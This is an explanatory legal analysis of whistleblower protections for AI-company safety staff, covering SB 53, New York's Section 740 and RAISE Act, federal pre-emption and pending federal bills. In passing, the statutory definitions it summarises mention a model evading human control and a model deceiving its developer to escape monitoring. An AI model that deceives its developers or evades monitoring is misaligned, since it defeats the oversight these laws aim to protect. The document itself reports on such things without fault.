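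Courts have struggled with similar cases. Joyce Quinlan, a human-resources executive at the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, copied more than 1,800 pages of company files to support a sex-discrimination claim. Her lawyer used a colleague's performance review from those files to question that colleague under oath, and the company fired her. In 2010 the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that an employer could punish her for taking documents but not for her lawyer's use of that review in the lawsuit. It told judges to weigh, among other things, how the employee got a document, whom she showed it to and whether she had broken a clear company policy.

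A test like that would help a researcher who came across a document in the course of her work and gave it only to her lawyer. It would help much less if she had sent it to an evaluator, even one her employer had hired. A judge would apply the test only years later, and meanwhile the colleagues who stayed have to guess what they may say. Korbak says some are now afraid to talk to outsiders at all.

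Written permission would protect staff better. Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures. OpenAI's November agreement with another evaluator, Apollo Research, allows the evaluators to discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees and requires both sides to keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). An authorised employee can later prove she had permission, but she may be less frank when her employer can read the record.

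### Whom a trade secret may be told to

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, provides immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law. A person can qualify in two ways.

An employee may disclose the secret to a federal, state or local official, "directly or indirectly", or to a lawyer, if she does so in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include it in a court filing if she files it under seal, so the public cannot read it. If she sues her employer for retaliating against her for reporting a suspected violation, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

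METR is neither a government official nor a lawyer, but an employee might argue that she told a government "indirectly" by giving METR material to pass on. That argument could work if METR had agreed to pass the material on in confidence, but it is weak when an evaluator is working for the company or plans to publish its findings. She needs the immunity only for material the company has not authorised her to share, such as a document it wanted to keep from the evaluator, and it probably would not protect her in that case.

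The requirement of a suspected violation matters just as much. If only company policy requires the safety lead's unfinished bioweapons test, she may have no violation to report, even to an official. If a law requires the test, she could safely take the results to a lawyer and ask what to do next.

Even that route carries legal risk. The insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, after he took company documents out of the office and gave them to his lawyer. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered Loftus to hand over the documents and refused to dismiss the case on the basis of the immunity, because he had not yet shown that he took them solely to report a violation. An employee may therefore have to defend a lawsuit before she can benefit from the immunity. The immunity also does not bar her employer from firing her or excuse breaking into files she had no right to open.

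### The 2024 exit agreements

OpenAI had an earlier dispute over what its staff could say. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company was asking departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI. He later said it had made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

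Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed it. OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and released former employees from the clause against criticising the company, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them.

The following month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They complained more broadly that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns outside their companies. They asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Until they had one, they wanted companies to tolerate staff who made risks public. OpenAI set up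 an anonymous hotline and in October 2024 published its policy for raising concerns, but it did not give staff a general right to take confidential concerns to an independent organisation. Two years later, Korbak and Balesni lost their jobs in a dispute over how they had dealt with such an organisation.

The company had also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He knew this was the reason but disputed it. He says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

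### Where an internal report goes

OpenAI's policy lets employees report concerns to a manager, the legal or human-resources staff, or the hotline. It forbids retaliation and recognises that employees may go to government agencies. In April 2025, the company promised in its Preparedness Framework for frontier AI to investigate reported breaches and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" on those it confirmed, though OpenAI itself decides what is proportional.

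The three researchers wrote to oversight bodies with different powers. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff, reviews test results and makes recommendations. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone he chooses decides on releases. The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, can overrule that decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirming that the committee can stop a release even if the framework would allow it.

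If the safety lead reached the committee on Tuesday, it could use that power to save her test by ordering the company to wait the nine days. The commitments to the attorneys general also make the committee harder to abolish than an ordinary company policy. But she could not enforce those commitments herself, and the committee has no published duty to hear her before Friday or explain its decision. Although it can stop a model, it has no evident power to reinstate a dismissed employee. The researchers had asked the oversight bodies for help, but the public reply came from OpenAI's research leaders.

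Anthropic's procedure covers less but specifies more clearly who receives a report. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Reports about that officer's conduct would go to a board member. The officer also had to tell the board regularly about confirmed breaches, so managers could not easily hide them. Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public.

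The weak point is that the officer helps decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so a complaint about a rushed release may be a complaint about the officer. An employee would be wise to send such a complaint to the board. The board can overrule management, but it can also approve changes to the policy, and the company again decides what corrective action is appropriate.

Anonymity protects an employee at either company less than it seems to. It may prevent retaliation if nobody guesses who she is, but if managers guess and fire her a month later for using an unapproved messaging app, she will have to prove they knew she made the report.

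## California and New York law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An older California law forbids employers from punishing staff who refuse to help break a statute. Together, they can protect a safety lead who refuses to skip a test that her company's framework requires, unless the company first removes the test from the framework. New York's protection is broader, because an employee there can refuse work she reasonably believes is dangerous even if it is legal. A valid federal order can override parts of both states' laws.

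### From published promise to protected refusal

AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text of SB 53 in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

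The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or, without meaningful human oversight, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

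SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and the company must follow that process. The law does not prescribe any particular test, but if the company promised to finish a bioweapons test before release, releasing the model without doing so violates the statute. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the rule covers, so the penalty alone may not deter a rushed release.

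SB 53 may matter more for its effect on an employee's right to refuse. Section 1102.5(c) of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in conduct that would break a state or federal statute or regulation. Before SB 53, skipping the safety lead's test would usually have broken only company policy, so this section would not have protected her for refusing. Now, if her manager tells her to approve the model by Friday with the test unfinished, he is telling her to help the company break a state statute, and the section protects her if she refuses.

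However, in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court held that an employee who relies on this rule must show that the activity would actually have broken a law. She could lose her claim if she makes an honest mistake about what the framework requires.

The law protects an employee more readily if she reports the problem. Section 1102.5(b), quoted in Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101*, covers an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation, even if reporting it is part of her job. Her employer therefore cannot argue that a safety lead who writes "the test is unfinished" was only doing her work. The report is also protected if her manager already knows about the problem. In 2023 the Supreme Court of California held that a bartender's complaint to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages for three shifts was a disclosure, even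 though he already knew about them. The owner had responded to the complaint by firing her and threatening to report her to the immigration authorities.

### Rewriting the framework first

A company that wants to skip a test can change its framework first. SB 53 requires the company to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but doesn't require it to give notice beforehand or get anyone's approval. The safety lead's company could drop the promise on Wednesday, release the model on Friday and publish its reasons the following month. By Friday the order to approve the release would probably be lawful, and California law would no longer protect her refusal.

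SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company will revise it, and the company still has to follow that published procedure. If the procedure requires a board vote, a manager cannot amend the framework by email, and skipping the vote would be a separate breach.

It is also unclear which version of the framework binds the company before it publishes a change. The lead could argue that the company must comply with the published version. The company would reply that a 30-day deadline for publishing a change makes sense only if the change can take effect before publication. The company's reading fits the text slightly better, but a court might hesitate to let it rely for a month on a rule that nobody outside the company had seen.

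Even if the company rewrites its framework, the act forbids it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. If the manager wanted the lead to certify that the test was complete, and the company planned to publish that claim, she could refuse regardless of what the framework now required. A company avoids this problem if it drops a test openly, though the public may not learn of the decision until after the model is released.

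A company that words its safety commitments vaguely can avoid having to amend them later. SB 53 asks a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and a promise to test "where appropriate" is hard to breach. Because staff can invoke a precise promise, lawyers have a reason to advise against making one.

### Reporting a danger under SB 53

SB 53 has its own whistleblower rules, which apply to frontier developers regardless of revenue. They protect a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This plainly includes the safety lead. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths caused by theft of a model's weights or loss of control of the model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

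She may make a report if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A violation is easier for her to show, because she knows that the company promised the test and has not finished it, but she cannot know how dangerous the model is until the test ends.

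If she does report a danger, the wording suits rare catastrophes better than British law, which requires the danger to be likely. A 2% chance that the model helps someone build a biological weapon could well be a foreseeable and material risk, but she would still have to persuade a court that the danger was specific and substantial.

The rules protect reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, or foreign bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. SB 53 prohibits only agreements that block reports to the listed recipients, so a company can still forbid staff to take its secrets to a newspaper. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*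 overstates the law's reach when it says SB 53 prohibits confidentiality agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company has to give the person who reported a monthly update and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding any who are accused in them. Because the law requires this procedure, the company cannot abolish it the way OpenAI and Anthropic could abolish their voluntary ones. However, monthly updates are little use to someone who must stop a release within days.

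If the company punishes her, the burden of proof favours her. In one California case, Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He refused and complained twice to the company's anonymous hotline. PPG eventually stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of him, and later fired him, citing poor sales. Lawson sued under section 1102.5, and in 2022 the Supreme Court of California held that he had to show only that his whistleblowing contributed to the dismissal, not that PPG's stated reason was a pretext. PPG then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. SB 53 has the same rule.

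A covered employee can also ask for a temporary injunction, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would scare other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. The injunction could put her back at work, whereas interim relief in Britain may only keep her salary coming. An employee who wins may recover her lawyers' fees. Under section 1102.5, an employer may also have to reinstate the employee and pay a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, according to CSUSB's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a university's notice to its staff.

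None of these remedies stops a model's release. An employee cannot sue to enforce the framework, and SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty but does not give the power to halt a release. The attorney general might try for an injunction under California's general law against unlawful business practices, but would have only three days to do it.

The definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who might see a problem first. It excludes an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk, and a salesperson who negotiates with the Pentagon. Section 1102.5 still protects them if they report a violation of SB 53 or refuse to take part in one, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law. Independent contractors and outside evaluators generally have neither protection, because both laws cover only employees.

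### Why military objections mostly fall outside the act

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The engineer whose tests show Gemini mistaking civilians for fighters could probably make a protected disclosure in London. If she worked in California instead, and the military's use of the model were lawful, the danger would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many people might die.

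The exclusion does not apply if the use is unlawful, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that it is, and she may know almost nothing about what happens on a classified network. Even then, the act would probably not cover a system whose targets an officer properly reviews, because violent conduct by a model counts only when there is no meaningful human oversight. Mass surveillance, the subject of one of Anthropic's two limits, normally does not cause the deaths or property damage that the definition requires.

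A company could write a ban on military uses into its framework, but SB 53 probably would not make that ban a legal duty, since the act defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The company could therefore drop the ban for a defence ministry without breaking the act.

The safety lead's bioweapons test is different, even if the Pentagon is the customer asking for speed, because she is testing for the risk that criminals or terrorists might use the model after its public release. Their conduct is not federal activity. Her company might argue that the risk came from the government's lawful request to hurry, but that reading seems strained because the company would be the one releasing the model.

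### New York's broader right to refuse

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who refuses to participate in an activity that she reasonably believes violates a law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Because a reasonable belief in such a danger is enough by itself, a safety lead in New York could refuse to approve the model even after her company had lawfully deleted the test from its framework. The full text is in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*.

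In 1996 New York's highest court rejected a claim by a General Electric employee who reasonably suspected a violation but could not prove one. Legislators amended the law, effective January 2022, so that employees need only a reasonable belief and no longer have to show both a violation and a danger.

Grace Pierce, the doctor who refused to work on the saccharin formula, would have had a better chance under this rule than she had in New Jersey. She might still have lost, because she had called the saccharin controversial rather than harmful. The safety lead has a similar problem because her test is unfinished. Nobody knows yet whether the model is dangerous, and a court could decide that an unknown danger is not specific. The safety lead would have a stronger case if early results had already shown the model giving useful advice on making a pathogen.

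Section 740 also covers more people than SB 53, including former employees and individual contractors, and it applies whether or not speaking up is part of the job. It forbids employers to retaliate by contacting immigration authorities or threatening to, which could matter to foreign safety staff. A worker who wins may get her job back and receive lost pay, lawyers' fees and, if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously, punitive damages.

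California treats employees better than New York in some respects. New York's law does not require the employer to justify the dismissal by clear and convincing evidence. It also lets a court order an employee to pay the company's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact. Before reporting to a public body, an employee must usually try to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She need not do so if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. The safety lead's manager fits that last description well.

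The biggest limit is that Section 740 generally protects only people who work in New York, while OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Two people who refuse to approve the same model could have different rights because they work in different offices.

### The RAISE Act and the reporting portal

New York's frontier model law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed agreed amendments the following March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53. Large developers must comply with their published frameworks and, as under SB 53, have 30 days to publish a change and the reasons for it. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and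 $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

New York requires more precision than California. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which should make it harder to write commitments so vague that no one can tell whether the company has broken them. New York also requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, so an order to keep quiet about one becomes unlawful sooner.

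The amended RAISE Act does not protect employees. An earlier version did, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Section 740 fills much of the gap. From January, an employee in New York who reasonably believes that her company is breaking its framework can refuse to help on the ground that breaking it violates the RAISE Act.

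On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited workers to report unsafe and illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential online portal. "Those developing AI have a responsibility to ensure their products are safe," she said, as quoted in Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*. Until the RAISE Act takes effect, her office can rely on a state data-security law, the federal law against computer hacking and its general power to sue over violations of law, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. In November, James announced a special unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. The unit was still hiring lawyers late that month, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

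The portal gives staff somewhere to send a report, but it does not change their legal protection. Section 740 would cover a New York employee who uses it, if she meets the conditions for going to a public body. For Californians, SB 53's list of recipients names "the Attorney General", which presumably means California's. Section 1102.5 protects reports to government agencies more generally, but only about violations of law. A Californian who wants to report a danger that breaks no law is therefore safer going to California's attorney general.

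### When federal law overrides these protections

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can expressly override state rules. Courts also set them aside when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state rule would obstruct Congress's purpose. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

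A federal order can suspend state law only if the order is valid. President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of some Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that his memorandum could not override Texas's rules, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. By the same reasoning, state law still applies when an official phones an AI company and asks it to hurry, or sends a formal letter that has no legal basis. But an employee may have to decide whether to obey such a letter long before a court rules on its legal basis.

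Suppose the government validly orders the safety lead's company to deliver its model by Friday, perhaps under the Defense Production Act if those powers are in force. The company cannot deliver on time and also run the test for nine more days, so the state duty to finish the test gives way to the order. In California she would probably also lose her right to refuse, because section 1102.5(c) protects her only if the release would break the law.

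She might keep her protection in New York. Section 740 lets her refuse because of the danger, and the company could ask someone else to approve the model, which would let it obey the federal order without punishing her. The government could answer that a right to refuse would obstruct the order if many people used it. The company might also invoke the compliance shield against a claim for damages. Her argument is still good, because the order requires the company to deliver a model, not to fire anyone.

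Federal contracts can have a similar effect. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A fixed delivery date might create such a conflict, but a clause allowing "any lawful use" would not, since the company could finish testing and still allow every lawful use. A company could therefore escape part of its duty by signing a contract it was free to refuse. The exception applies to the whole act, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might also limit what a covered employee may report.

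The earlier version of the RAISE Act also had an exception for federal contracts, but the amended text has none. A company that relied on a federal contract as a defense in New York would need an argument from federal law. The Supreme Court has accepted such an argument in lawsuits over military equipment. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash at sea but drowned, and his father sued, blaming an escape hatch that opened outwards. In 1988 the Court held that state law cannot make a contractor pay for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers only the contractor knew about.

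Boyle concerned compensation for accidents, so it does not settle whether a contractor may ignore a state safety statute. The duty to warn gives a company a reason to pass on what its safety staff have found. But the duty covers only known dangers, so a company that stops a test early may not know of any danger it would have to warn about.

### Bills that would replace the state laws

Congress could override the state rules for every developer. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block, for three years unless Congress renewed it, state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft also contained whistleblower protections (Future of Privacy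 Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act, which the House sent to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would require frontier developers to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations. In September nearly half of the country's attorneys general asked Congress not to pre-empt state laws (Steele, *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*, 2026).

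*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the chances of her version. If the current Congress ends in January without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A separate federal whistleblower bill was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

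For employees, the wording of any federal duty would matter as much as the pre-emption clause, because Section 1102.5 protects refusals to violate federal as well as state statutes. If Congress overrode SB 53 but required companies to follow their own safety plans, a California employee could still refuse an order to break one. If it instead required companies only to publish plans, her refusal would once again be based on a company promise rather than a statute.

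## The proposed federal whistleblower law and the problem of secrets

Federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers industry by industry, and Congress has not passed a law for AI. A Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025), would protect staff anywhere in the country who report serious dangers from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. It would not protect a safety lead who refuses to approve a release, and would do little for someone whose evidence is classified.

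### What staff could report

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. That would include the engineers and salespeople whom SB 53's whistleblower rules leave out.

An employee could report any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. She could also report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill covers security vulnerabilities too, meaning lapses that could let someone, such as a foreign government, steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. In each case she needs only a reasonable belief, so she would still be protected if she made a reasonable mistake.

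*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains why the rule on dangers matters most. In its hypothetical example, a company's tests show that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. It is highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, so a law that covers only violations might not protect an employee who told the government.

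Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative harms. Federal civil servants have had similar protection for decades, and their cases suggest how a court might decide which harms are too speculative. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. In her case, a federal appeals court told judges in 2008 to consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers got her job back in 2011. Under that approach, a 2% chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon would be a low probability of a very serious harm, so the safety lead would have a respectable case.

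She could report to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she could tell a supervisor or anyone she reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or stop the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

Before suing, an employee would have to complain to the Department of Labor within 90 days of the retaliation, under a procedure that Congress created for airline workers in 2000. As under SB 53, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

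For the lawsuit only, the bill also sets much longer limits of six years from the retaliation and three years from when the employee learned the relevant facts, with a maximum of ten. The Legal 500 gives six years as the time for filing a claim, but an employee who relied on that figure could miss the deadline for the complaint that must come first. The bill does not specify whether the six-year or the three-year limit prevails for the lawsuit. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, assume that the later date counts. That is probably right, since otherwise the ten-year maximum would have no effect.

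An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her lawyers' fees. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration before she sought relief.

### Whether it protects refusal

The bill protects employees who provide information or help with investigations, but refusing to sign a release doesn't count as either. A safety lead who refused should therefore explain why in writing, because the explanation would count as a report to her supervisor. Her company could still say it fired her for disobeying an order. It would have to prove that it would have fired her even if she had reported nothing, and it might succeed, because companies often dismiss people who refuse direct orders.

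Congress has protected workers in other industries who refuse unsafe work. A truck driver, for example, may refuse to drive a vehicle if she reasonably fears its condition could seriously injure her or the public, and her employer has not fixed it after she asked. A similar rule for AI would give staff nationwide roughly the same right to refuse that New York's law gives employees in that state.

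Gitau and colleagues propose a narrower protection for people who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state law on AI. This would improve on California's rule, which requires the order to actually be unlawful, but it would not help the lead once the company had rewritten its framework.

### Where the bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a matching bill in the House. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

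In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Congress almost always passes that bill, so an amendment to it has better prospects than most stand-alone bills. In late September, according to The Legal 500, Grassley tried to get S. 1792 through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The attempt did not make the bill law.

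Despite support from both parties, the bill was still pending in early November. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027. Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025 that the bill seemed as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen and that industry had not seriously opposed it.

### The House draft

Obernolte and Lori Trahan included their own whistleblower section in the draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The section's procedure, remedies and ban on waivers closely match those in Grassley's bill. But it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law or regulations, and omits security vulnerabilities. On that definition alone, the safety lead could report her unfinished test only if federal law required the test.

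The draft may still cover much of what its definition leaves out, because it also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the whistleblower law for federal civil servants. One paragraph covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, regardless of how the employer responded. The other includes a right to refuse an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation.

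If courts applied both paragraphs to AI companies, the draft would in some ways protect staff better than Grassley's bill. The wording partly supports this reading, because it covers protected conduct towards a supervisor, and refusing a supervisor's order is such conduct. But a company would reply that Congress wrote the two paragraphs for government employees and would not have used a cross-reference to give private staff a right to disobey. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating the right directly.

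The sponsors had split the draft into separate bills. In September, Obernolte said the bills could be recombined for a House vote in December, Saxena reported.

### What critics would change

Gitau and colleagues support Grassley's bill but want Congress to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that her company had handled it badly, and that the company could point to any response, however cosmetic. For example, if the lead's manager had promised to finish the bioweapons test after the release, the company would call that an appropriate response. The criticism is somewhat overstated, because the lead would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, but removing the words would spare her from having to argue that point.

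The bill's omission of outside evaluators is more serious. It bars employers from retaliating against people they pay, but a METR researcher who studies OpenAI's models is paid by METR. If she reported a danger, OpenAI could end her access without violating the bill. The same problem affects embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with access inside a developer much like an employee's. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Sayidali and colleagues also worry about unpaid academics and volunteer testers, whom a company can shut out under its terms of service.

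The bill also does not say whether back pay includes equity. An engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and is out of work for six months would receive about $557,000 in double back pay if equity counted and half that if it didn't. She might also lose shares she had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to treat taking back equity as retaliation.

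Both groups of critics also want to stop companies from writing gag clauses in the first place. Under Grassley's bill, a confidentiality agreement could not override an employee's rights, but an employee who didn't know that might still stay silent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, has a rule against impeding reports to it, and under that rule it can punish a company merely for imposing such an agreement. One case in the 2024 fiscal year led to an $18 million penalty.

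Gitau and colleagues propose that the government grant staff on visas work permission and a stay of removal for up to two years if retaliation threatens their right to remain in the country. The British biologist could then pursue a complaint without first finding a new sponsor. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious, but not disclosure of classified information. Bullock and Arnold, by contrast, think the bill's limited list of recipients is sensible because a very broad law could let disgruntled staff take trade secrets to competitors.

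### Existing protection for defence contractors' staff

Some AI staff already have federal protection because their employers work for the Pentagon. Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code bars defence contractors and subcontractors from punishing employees who report, among other things, violations of law related to a defence contract, gross mismanagement of such a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Gitau and colleagues point to a similar law, section 4712 of title 41, which covers staff of other federal contractors.

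A Google engineer whose tests showed Gemini mistaking civilians for fighters could use section 4701 to report the problem even if the military was acting lawfully. She could go to an inspector general, a member of Congress, a congressional committee's representative, the Pentagon officials who manage the contract, or someone at Google responsible for investigating misconduct. Her case would be stronger if Americans were in danger, because a court might read "public" to mean the American public.

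If Google fired her, she would have three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. She could sue if the Pentagon denied relief, or generally if it had not decided within 210 days. That wait is slightly longer than under Grassley's bill, but the much longer deadline for the first complaint makes her less likely to lose a good case by filing late.

Section 4701 also bars a contractor from retaliating at a Pentagon official's request. The exception is a directive that leaves the contractor no choice and that the official has the authority to give. An official who wanted a safety lead removed could therefore do more harm by issuing a formal order than by asking informally.

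Congress is considering stronger whistleblower protections for contractors' staff. The stated purpose of the House's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* includes protecting whistleblowers "when a Federal employee orders a reprisal", according to the text in the Congressional Record. The 2025 version introduced in the House would also have protected contractors' staff who refused an order to break a law, rule or regulation. The Senate passed its own bill of the same name on 29 April 2026, according to Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation.

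Section 4701 has a large gap for intelligence work. It does not cover a contractor's employee whose report relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or who discovered the problem while working for one. The National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency are part of the Pentagon, so the exclusion can apply to a defence contract. The Google engineer could use section 4701 if she found the fault while helping an army unit, but not if she found it while helping the National Security Agency.

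In 2018 Congress gave employees of intelligence contractors separate protection against retaliation for lawful reports to certain officials. But it left enforcement to the president and gave employees no ordinary right to sue. Those who see the most secret uses of AI therefore have less access to a court than other AI workers.

### Who may see classified evidence

Neither section 4701 nor Grassley's bill gives anyone permission to disclose classified information. Grassley's bill protects only a "lawful act", and it is generally unlawful to give secrets to someone without the right clearance and a need to know them. The law may therefore bar the engineer from showing her evidence even to someone on the list of recipients.

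An inspector general's office is usually the safest choice, because it has cleared investigators and secure ways to receive documents. Members of Congress do not need clearances, but their staff do, and a member who does not work on defence or intelligence may have no need to know. A manager at the whistleblower's company, her lawyer and the Labor Department investigator who handles her complaint may lack the right clearance. She could send any of these people an unclassified message saying that she has found a danger and needs a secure way to explain it.

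A 1998 law lets contractors' staff take an "urgent concern" about intelligence matters to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious problem in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. Test results showing that a model picks the wrong targets might therefore qualify, but an argument that no AI should help pick targets would not.

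Giving classified evidence to a journalist is a crime in most circumstances, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. Reality Winner, who worked for a National Security Agency contractor, sent a news site one classified report on Russian hacking. In 2018 a judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

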